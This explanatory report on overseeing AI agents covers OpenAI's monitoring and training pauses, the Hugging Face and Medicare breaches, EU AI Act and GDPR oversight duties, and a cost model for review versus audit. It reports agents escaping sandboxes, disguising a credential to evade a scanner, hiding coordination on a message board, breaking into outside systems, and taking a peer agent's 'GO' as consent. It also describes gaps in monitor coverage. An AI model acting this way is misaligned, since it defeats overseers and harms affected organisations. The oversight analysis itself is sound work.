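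The contract's initial 12-month term ended around 24 October 2026. The Office may grant one extension of up to a year, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. It is unclear whether the Office granted one, but HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list. Without an extension, the state's promise not to enforce its licensing rules would have lapsed, and Doctronic would have had to submit a final report on any harm, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days.

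Even with a full extension, Doctronic may run out of time before phase three. If its first 250 patients took seven months or more, another 1,000 at the same pace would take at least 28 months, longer than the whole extended contract. The pace could increase as more people hear about the service, or Doctronic may have reached 250 patients earlier and the Office kept it in phase one for longer. If neither is true, the state would have to cut short the review of 1,000 patients or sign a new agreement before it could try sampled audit.

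## OpenAI's long-horizon agents: access withdrawn and restored under monitoring

Utah is widening an AI system's freedom in stages and could still reverse course, as OpenAI already has with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused internal use of the model after it acted outside its instructions, then restored limited access under a new kind of monitoring.

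### What the model did

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but the contest asks entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't take the disclosure back, because six later record-setting entries cite it.

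In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. Anthropic withholds such explanations from its reviewing model, but here the explanation was the clearest evidence of wrongdoing.

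### Why checks on single actions miss harmful sequences

Some harm arises only from a combination of steps. In Hossain and colleagues' example, an agent copied forbidden data into a file, then asked to send the file. OpenAI argues that safeguards for long runs must therefore check what outcome a series of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Ambiguous steps are also more informative when considered together. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves an agent trying to get around a restriction. Suppose also that several kinds of odd but permissible action, such as looking through system settings, each occur in 50% of those sessions and 10% of ordinary ones. Each kind that appears in a session then multiplies the odds of a problem by five.

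| Odd actions seen so far | Probability that the agent is evading a restriction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 38% |

A reviewer who sees only one of these actions would be right to approve it, but the four together are good reason for a monitor with the full history to stop the session. The calculation exaggerates the effect of combining the signs because it assumes they are independent, when a badly documented system could lead an honest agent to do all four.

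OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better.

The new monitor reads the whole sequence of steps and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Codex's Auto-review can also interrupt an agent, but only after repeated refusals, while the new monitor can react to steps that nobody refused. Because this monitoring works like an audit during the task, the agent doesn't have to wait for permission and keeps most of its autonomy, but a harmful step may run before the pause. For actions such as publishing, sequence monitoring is therefore more useful as an addition to prior approval than as a replacement for it.

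To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but it gives no numbers, and the model didn't always misbehave again in the replays. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. This included a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, and did no damage only because it timed out. The rating is fair if it describes only the result, but generous if it also covers the damage the command could have done.

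OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its July article and saw no serious circumvention between then and the article. It has adjusted the monitor to interrupt users less often. It says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but outsiders can't verify that because OpenAI hasn't published the monitor's catch rate or false-block rate.

### The evaluations nobody was monitoring

On the day OpenAI published that article, it traced a much more serious incident to its own agents. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the evaluation. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. Most of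 the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these evaluations. The incident is therefore evidence of a gap in coverage, and doesn't show how well sequence monitoring works where it is used.

Some employees had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. The leaders responding to the outage didn't know how significant the board was, and evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had rebuilt the board, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI had a record of the activity, and some people had read part of it, but the information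 didn't reach the people who could have stopped the evaluations.

The agents also accepted approval from one another. One recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation. An approval step offers no protection if the agent accepts consent from anyone, so OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

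### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It later clarified that the pause had not halted all research and that some workloads had resumed.

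OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual incentive in an approval queue, where a tired reviewer lets the agent continue by clicking "yes".

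The alerts themselves may take up to 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the system detects a problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. At that rate, monitoring would cost roughly $20 for every $100 spent running the models, not counting staff time or delays.

In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, according to OpenAI, monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then again paused training of its most capable models.

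The September breach is better evidence for the monitors than OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, because it was new and real. In the replay, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the actual break-in. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so they should do well on it. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) adds that no independent party has published a validation of the replay. The September breach is still a single case, and the record would not include any breach the monitors missed.

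NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that in the expanded system, for frontier training and internal Codex sessions, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A suspicious result goes to an investigating agent, which can read the full history. Long turns could leave long gaps between checks, so OpenAI is moving towards a maximum interval of 30 minutes.

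#### Safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that developers work towards safety cases for reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already expect them in fields such as nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The proposal includes storing agents' transcripts so nobody can alter them, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert.

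A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give reasons for continuing before a problem appears, whereas an ordinary pause begins when someone finds one. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and limited its proposal to reinforcement learning, leaving out deployment. It also wrote the proposal for itself, and a safety case is much weaker if the company that wants to continue training also decides whether the argument is good enough.

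### What outside reviewers examined

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that three researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI, and that OpenAI did not pay them but could redact non-public information. They studied the period from 26 June to 13 July, but not the earlier episodes in training or OpenAI's repairs. Their work therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but not the claim that it couldn't happen again.

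The same groups tested the monitoring system in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. They found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to escape their restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this.

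CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that reviewers estimated monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more capable model. If harmful activity were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that detected 90% of the harmful activity it covered would detect about 68% to 85% of the total. That share would be lower if an agent could choose unmonitored routes.

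The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so OpenAI may have closed much of the gap since. They gave the company a 61-page report but published only a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any removals. The review is considerably better than relying on OpenAI alone, but readers cannot judge from the summary how serious the flaws were.

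### What had resumed by December 2026

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access during training.

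| Activity | Latest position | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | Limited access restored before 20 July | A monitor reads the whole sequence and can pause it |
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Resumed on 1 October | No live internet access; monitoring of every run with Astra-level models |
| Internal use of Codex | Monitoring in place by late October | Covers all internal traffic |
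| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | More time to meet OpenAI's safety standards |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The conditions in the table also come from OpenAI's own description of its practice.

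Monitoring helped return the long-horizon model to use, but OpenAI resumed frontier training only after also restricting what its agents could reach, so the company evidently didn't think closer monitoring was enough. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why discretion matters after release too. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and would proceed without asking permission. Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused.

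### The Medicare portal: having a record, reading it and telling someone

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal doesn't hold individual patients' data.

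Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Why the portal stayed online |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had a record but hadn't documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but hadn't told Services Australia |
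| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Services Australia hadn't read OpenAI's email |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia was confirming the weakness |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier, in which case the first period was shorter and the second longer. Either way, 83 of the roughly 88 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.

OpenAI and Services Australia both had logs when the breach happened, but neither acted on them for almost two months. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, which it could not have done without logs. Services Australia later used its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Its systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus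 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A company needs some time to avoid false alarms, especially when sorting through incidents involving more than 100 organisations. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Services Australia took the portal offline less than six days after receiving the email. At the same pace, if warned on 12 August, it would have closed the portal by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than it did, and anyone else who found the weakness would have had less time to use it.

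OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. This is a normal way to report a flaw in someone else's software, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had exploited the flaw. A direct call to the agency's security staff would have been more appropriate, and wouldn't have depended on a daily check of the inbox.

Reporting then slowed within the government. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only on 19 September. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. The public heard about it on 24 September. A duty to tell the owner of an affected system doesn't ensure that its minister, an AI regulator or the people who rely on the service find out.

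By mid-September, news reports described an OpenAI timetable for publicly reporting incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. But OpenAI set this timetable itself, unlike the legal deadlines in the EU AI Act, and it would still have decided when an incident was ready for disclosure.

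## The EU AI Act: logs, human oversight and incident reports

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight, and sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but only for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between providers, which develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Suppose an employer (the deployer) buys a recruitment agent from a software company (the provider). The agent reads job applications, rejects most candidates by email and invites the rest to interviews.

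### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models cover them, but describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary". According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as credit scoring, education and recruitment.

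A coding agent that deletes branches or a shopping agent that buys concert tickets would normally not be high-risk under the Act. An agent that renews prescriptions could be high-risk if EU law treated it as a medical device. A recruitment agent is clearly high-risk if it filters CVs or evaluates candidates, because Annex III covers both uses, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes.

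Some systems on the list can be exempt from the classification, for example if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. But the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, so an agent that assesses candidates wouldn't qualify.

According to the draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider also can't exempt a system from the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is sensible, since an employer could otherwise avoid all the other safeguards by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. The vendor can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among a screening agent, a ranking agent and an email agent either. The law firm Freshfields explains that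 the Commission would assess the combined system, and Arthur Cox, another law firm, adds that this covers agents coordinating linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, an agent is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the provider does exclude recruitment consistently and an employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the agent's intended purpose. A small firm could then have to provide adequate logging and controls, which it may be unable to build. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

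### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

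The Act's incident-reporting article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems have been postponed, so reporting presumably starts on the same dates as those rules, even though the article itself was not postponed.

A recruitment agent already on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. Replacing the underlying model could change which candidates the agent rejects, so there is a good case for treating it as a significant change, but vendors may disagree. Under the draft guidelines, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

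Some rules already apply. Since August 2026, an agent that chats with candidates has had to disclose that it is an AI system. Emotion recognition in the workplace has been illegal since February 2025, with limited exceptions.

### What the logs must contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, online edition) requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

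The vendor of a recruitment system has to work out what is relevant to log. An entry that reads "Application 4,112 rejected" would record an event but hardly help anyone find a risk. A useful entry would also identify the CV, the job criteria, and the version of the model and its instructions, and show whether anyone opened the application before the rejection.

Good logs can also reveal harm that isn't visible in any single decision. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the agent invites 100 of the men but only 70 of the women. A recruiter reading one application at a time could find every rejection defensible. But chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the employer would have good reason to investigate. With 100 applicants of each sex and the same rates, the agent would invite 10 men and 7 women, a difference that could easily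 be due to chance. The employer therefore needs to combine the logs from many vacancies, and it needs lawful access to the candidates' sex to make the comparison.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods. An employer that audits once a year but keeps logs for only six months will have no logs for half of the year. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may control no logs at all, so it should secure access to them in the contract. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve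 the logs.

### What Article 14 leaves to the agent

Human oversight may reduce the agent's discretion more directly than logging does. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

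These rules don't require a person to approve every action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This double check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It may therefore be absent in some settings where a wrong match could lead to an arrest.

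For other systems, Article 14 allows an arrangement close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the agent acts first and a person can reverse the result. But the oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A vendor that gives its agent more autonomy must therefore provide for stronger oversight, though the article doesn't specify how much stronger.

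Suppose the recruitment agent proposes to reject 1,700 of 2,000 applicants, and a careful review of each rejection takes three minutes. Reviewing every rejection before approving it would take 85 hours. The employer could instead hold the rejection emails for two days while a recruiter checks a tenth of them, which would take 8.5 hours. She could restore anyone in her sample whom the agent had wrongly rejected, and stop the whole batch if she found several mistakes. She would miss most isolated errors because she wouldn't check the other 1,530 rejections, but the agent would keep most of its autonomy. Without the delay, her ability to reverse a rejection would be much less useful, because the candidate may already have accepted another job.

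If the recruiter uses the stop control after the agent has sent 800 of the emails, a safe state would mean that the other 900 stay unsent and that she can see which candidates the agent has already emailed.

Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons", meaning humans, so a reviewing model like those in Claude Code and Codex probably couldn't replace the recruiter. It could select which rejections she should read.

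#### Giving the overseer real authority

The employer supplies the people who use the vendor's controls. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, these overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter lacks authority if she needs her manager's permission to restore a candidate. If she has one eight-hour day to review all 1,700 rejections, she gets about 17 seconds for each, which is hardly adequate support. IAPP would look for details that an organisation chart doesn't show: a named reviewer, what she may decide, what triggers an intervention, where she can escalate a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

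Article 26 can also take away the agent's discretion, because an employer that has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The employer must also tell candidates that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

### Where the GDPR requires a human decision

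The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring prior approval, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act doesn't displace this right. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that providers of agents have duties under both laws, as well as under cybersecurity and product liability rules.

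Adding a token human step doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a job candidate's score that recruiters almost always follow. Whether Article 22 applied would then depend largely on who had real authority over the rejection.

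Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automation to shortlist candidates before entering into a contract. Consent is a weaker basis, because a candidate who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the candidate can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

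| How the employer uses the agent | Compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act? | Compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks candidates, and a recruiter reads the applications and decides | Yes, if she can disregard the ranking | Yes |
| It proposes rejections, and a recruiter approves the list unread | Doubtful | Only under an exception, because her approval is a formality |
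| It sends rejections, and a recruiter checks a sample and any complaints | Probably, if she can intervene effectively | Only under an exception |
| It sends rejections that nobody can reverse | No | Not under the contract or consent exception |

The two-day hold with a one-tenth sample belongs in the third row. It may be good oversight under the AI Act, but no person considers the other 1,530 rejections, so the employer still needs an exception for them.

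An agent allowed to send invitations but not rejections would still effectively reject the remaining candidates if it filled every interview slot. A recruiter would have to consider their applications while places were still available.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could be such a breach. The provider must report to the authorities in the country where the incident occurred. If the exact place is unknown, draft Commission guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* suggests using the deployer's business location.

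The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and in an ordinary case the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first, which would address the kind of reason OpenAI gave for its delay in reporting the Medicare breach. But Article 73 would probably not have applied to that breach even in Europe, because it happened during an internal test and the Act generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market.

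After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. The employer could suspend the recruitment agent, which would prevent further harm without destroying evidence.

The main weakness of the reporting rule is that it depends on someone noticing the incident. A death or a failed power grid is hard to miss, but a rejected candidate sees only her own rejection. If the employer never compares the 70 women invited with the 100 men, the 15 days may never start. Even a known gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the applicants may differ in relevant ways. A cautious company could therefore spend months deciding whether it has an incident. Regular checks of the logs would therefore reveal more of these cases than a shorter deadline would.

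### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that rules like these can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. But the evidence he reviewed suggests that people struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad recommendations and override good ones, sometimes adding bias of their own.

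Green argues that requiring human oversight that doesn't work creates a false sense of security. Because a person is nominally in charge, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that the public would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for choosing and building the system. Article 22 of the GDPR is open to this criticism because it can encourage employers to add a human step without showing that it improves decisions. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* makes a similar complaint about Article 14 of the AI Act.

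Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands, which gives Green's first claim some support. But reviewers caught far more under other conditions, so the evidence doesn't show that people are unable to oversee AI at all.

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 is only one safeguard. It is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. It also mentions automation bias, and Article 26 requires overseers to have competence and authority. These provisions weaken the comparison with policies that simply put a person in charge, but Green's concern remains, because an employer may still buy a worse agent than it otherwise would if it trusts its recruiters to catch the mistakes.

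In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around this. He adapts principles from democratic government that are designed to allow for fallible officials, such as collective decisions and limited mandates. He also separates oversight that forms part of a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. A recruiter who must approve each of the recruitment agent's rejections needs time for every case, while one who corrects its mistakes afterwards needs a good way to find them.

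#### Testing the overseers

Another reply is to test whether oversight works before relying on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how effective the overseers are. A checklist could confirm that the recruitment agent has a stop button and that the recruiter has attended a course, but she might still approve every bad rejection the agent makes.

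A better test would insert wrong rejections into her normal work. The employer could create 50 fictional candidates who clearly meet the criteria, have the software mark them as rejected, and count how many she restores. If she restored 40, her catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The employer should add these cases a few at a time, also count how many correct rejections she reverses, and repeat the test after a few months.

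If she restored only five, the employer would be doing what Green warns against if it kept her sign-off and recorded that a human had reviewed each case. It should instead improve the information she sees, give her fewer cases or let the agent reject fewer people. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which gives regulators a reasonable basis for demanding such evidence. It is unclear whether they will, and checklists are easier for everyone involved.

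Green's proposal goes further and would require government agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, support any planned oversight with empirical evidence, and obtain public approval before adopting the system. The evidence requirement would suit private employers just as well. Public approval of every company's recruitment software would be far less practical, but workers' representatives or an equality body could review the evidence. A successful test of the recruiter wouldn't show that the employer's criteria are fair, so it would answer only part of Green's objection.

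### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, define checkpoints where a person must approve, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and check that this oversight remains effective. The framework is more specific than Article 14 about when an agent should stop and ask. An employer following it would probably put a checkpoint before the rejection emails, whereas Article 14 leaves open whether one is needed.

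*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an international meeting held in May. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. It places auditability under design and development, along with limiting an agent's access to what it needs and making its identity traceable. It places human oversight under operation. Article 12 of the AI Act similarly makes logging part of the system's design. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to verify, and they call for research on how to check it.

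| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Organisations whose processing of personal data the GDPR covers, now |
| Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Nobody, though Singapore's existing laws still apply |
| Singapore Consensus | Nobody; it describes itself as "not a policy document" |

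Customers can make voluntary texts binding on vendors by writing them into contracts. Without waiting for December 2027, an employer buying a recruitment agent today could require the vendor to provide approval checkpoints and detailed logs, and to report incidents promptly.

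## How much audit to require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight that matches the risks, but it gives no method for calculating how much is enough. A principal can start by working out the value and cost of reviewing one action, then apply the result to all actions of the same kind. The dollar figures in this section are illustrative.

### What one review is worth

Suppose an agent is about to take an action that has a probability p of causing a loss L. A reviewer stops a harmful action with probability c, her catch rate, so prior approval prevents an expected loss of p·c·L. Her review costs r, including the delay. She may also stop harmless work. The action is harmless with probability 1 − p, she wrongly blocks it with probability f, and a wrong block costs b. Prior approval therefore pays when

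p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·b.

Suppose p is one in 1,000, L is $5,000 and r is $1, about a minute's work for someone who costs $60 an hour. This example leaves out wrong blocks for now. Without review, the expected loss is $5 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, prevents $0.68 of that loss, so the company loses $0.32 on each review. A reviewer who catches 89%, as the reviewing model did in the same test, prevents $4.45, so the company gains $3.45. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%, so a company that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate can't tell whether review is worth its cost.

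The probability of harm is harder to estimate. With the weaker reviewer, approval is worthwhile only if more than one action in 680 is harmful, but with the stronger one the threshold is one in 4,450. A company applying the 3/n bound from Utah's prescription renewals would need about 13,000 actions without a harmful one to be confident that the rate is below one in 4,450. Until then, it has a reason to keep the stronger reviewer.

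Wrong blocks can change which reviewer is best. For example, auto mode's quick filter alone catches 93.4% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones, while the full review catches 83% and blocks 0.4%. If a wrong block costs $20 and both reviewers cost the same to run, the filter is worth $2.97 per action and the full review is worth $4.07. The filter becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds about $15,600.

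The loss should include harm to people other than the principal, such as customers or the owners of an affected system, or the company will require too little review. Under the rule, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $5,000, so a company that couldn't survive the larger loss should require more review than the rule suggests.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a cap on the whole oversight budget, based on Gordon and Loeb's model of information security spending, in which the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the example, the cap would allow $1.84 per review, but a review that cost $4 and prevented $4.45 in losses would still be worth buying. The cap depends on assumptions about how quickly extra spending loses its effect, which don't fit a case in which every review brings the same benefit.

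### Actions that someone can undo

An after-the-fact audit can't prevent a loss, but it may let someone recover a share v of it. If an auditor is as good at finding harmful actions as a reviewer, auditing one action is worth p·c·v·L minus the cost of the audit. Audits often cost less than approvals because the agent doesn't have to wait. Suppose delay accounts for 40 cents of the $1 cost of a review, so an audit costs 60 cents, and both catch 89% of harmful actions.

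| Share of the loss an audit can recover | Possible example | Net value of prior approval | Net value of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A wrong edit to a file under version control | $3.45 | $3.85 |
| 95% | A deleted branch whose identifier is in the log | $3.45 | $3.63 |
| 60% | A mistaken payment that some recipients return | $3.45 | $2.07 |
| 0% | A published password | $3.45 | –$0.60 |

In this example, audit is better only if it recovers more than 91% of the loss. If delay cost $2 per action, that threshold would fall to 55%. The choice therefore depends on both how long the agent waits and what it might break. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter limits on authority for trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders than for drafting an email or flagging a database entry.

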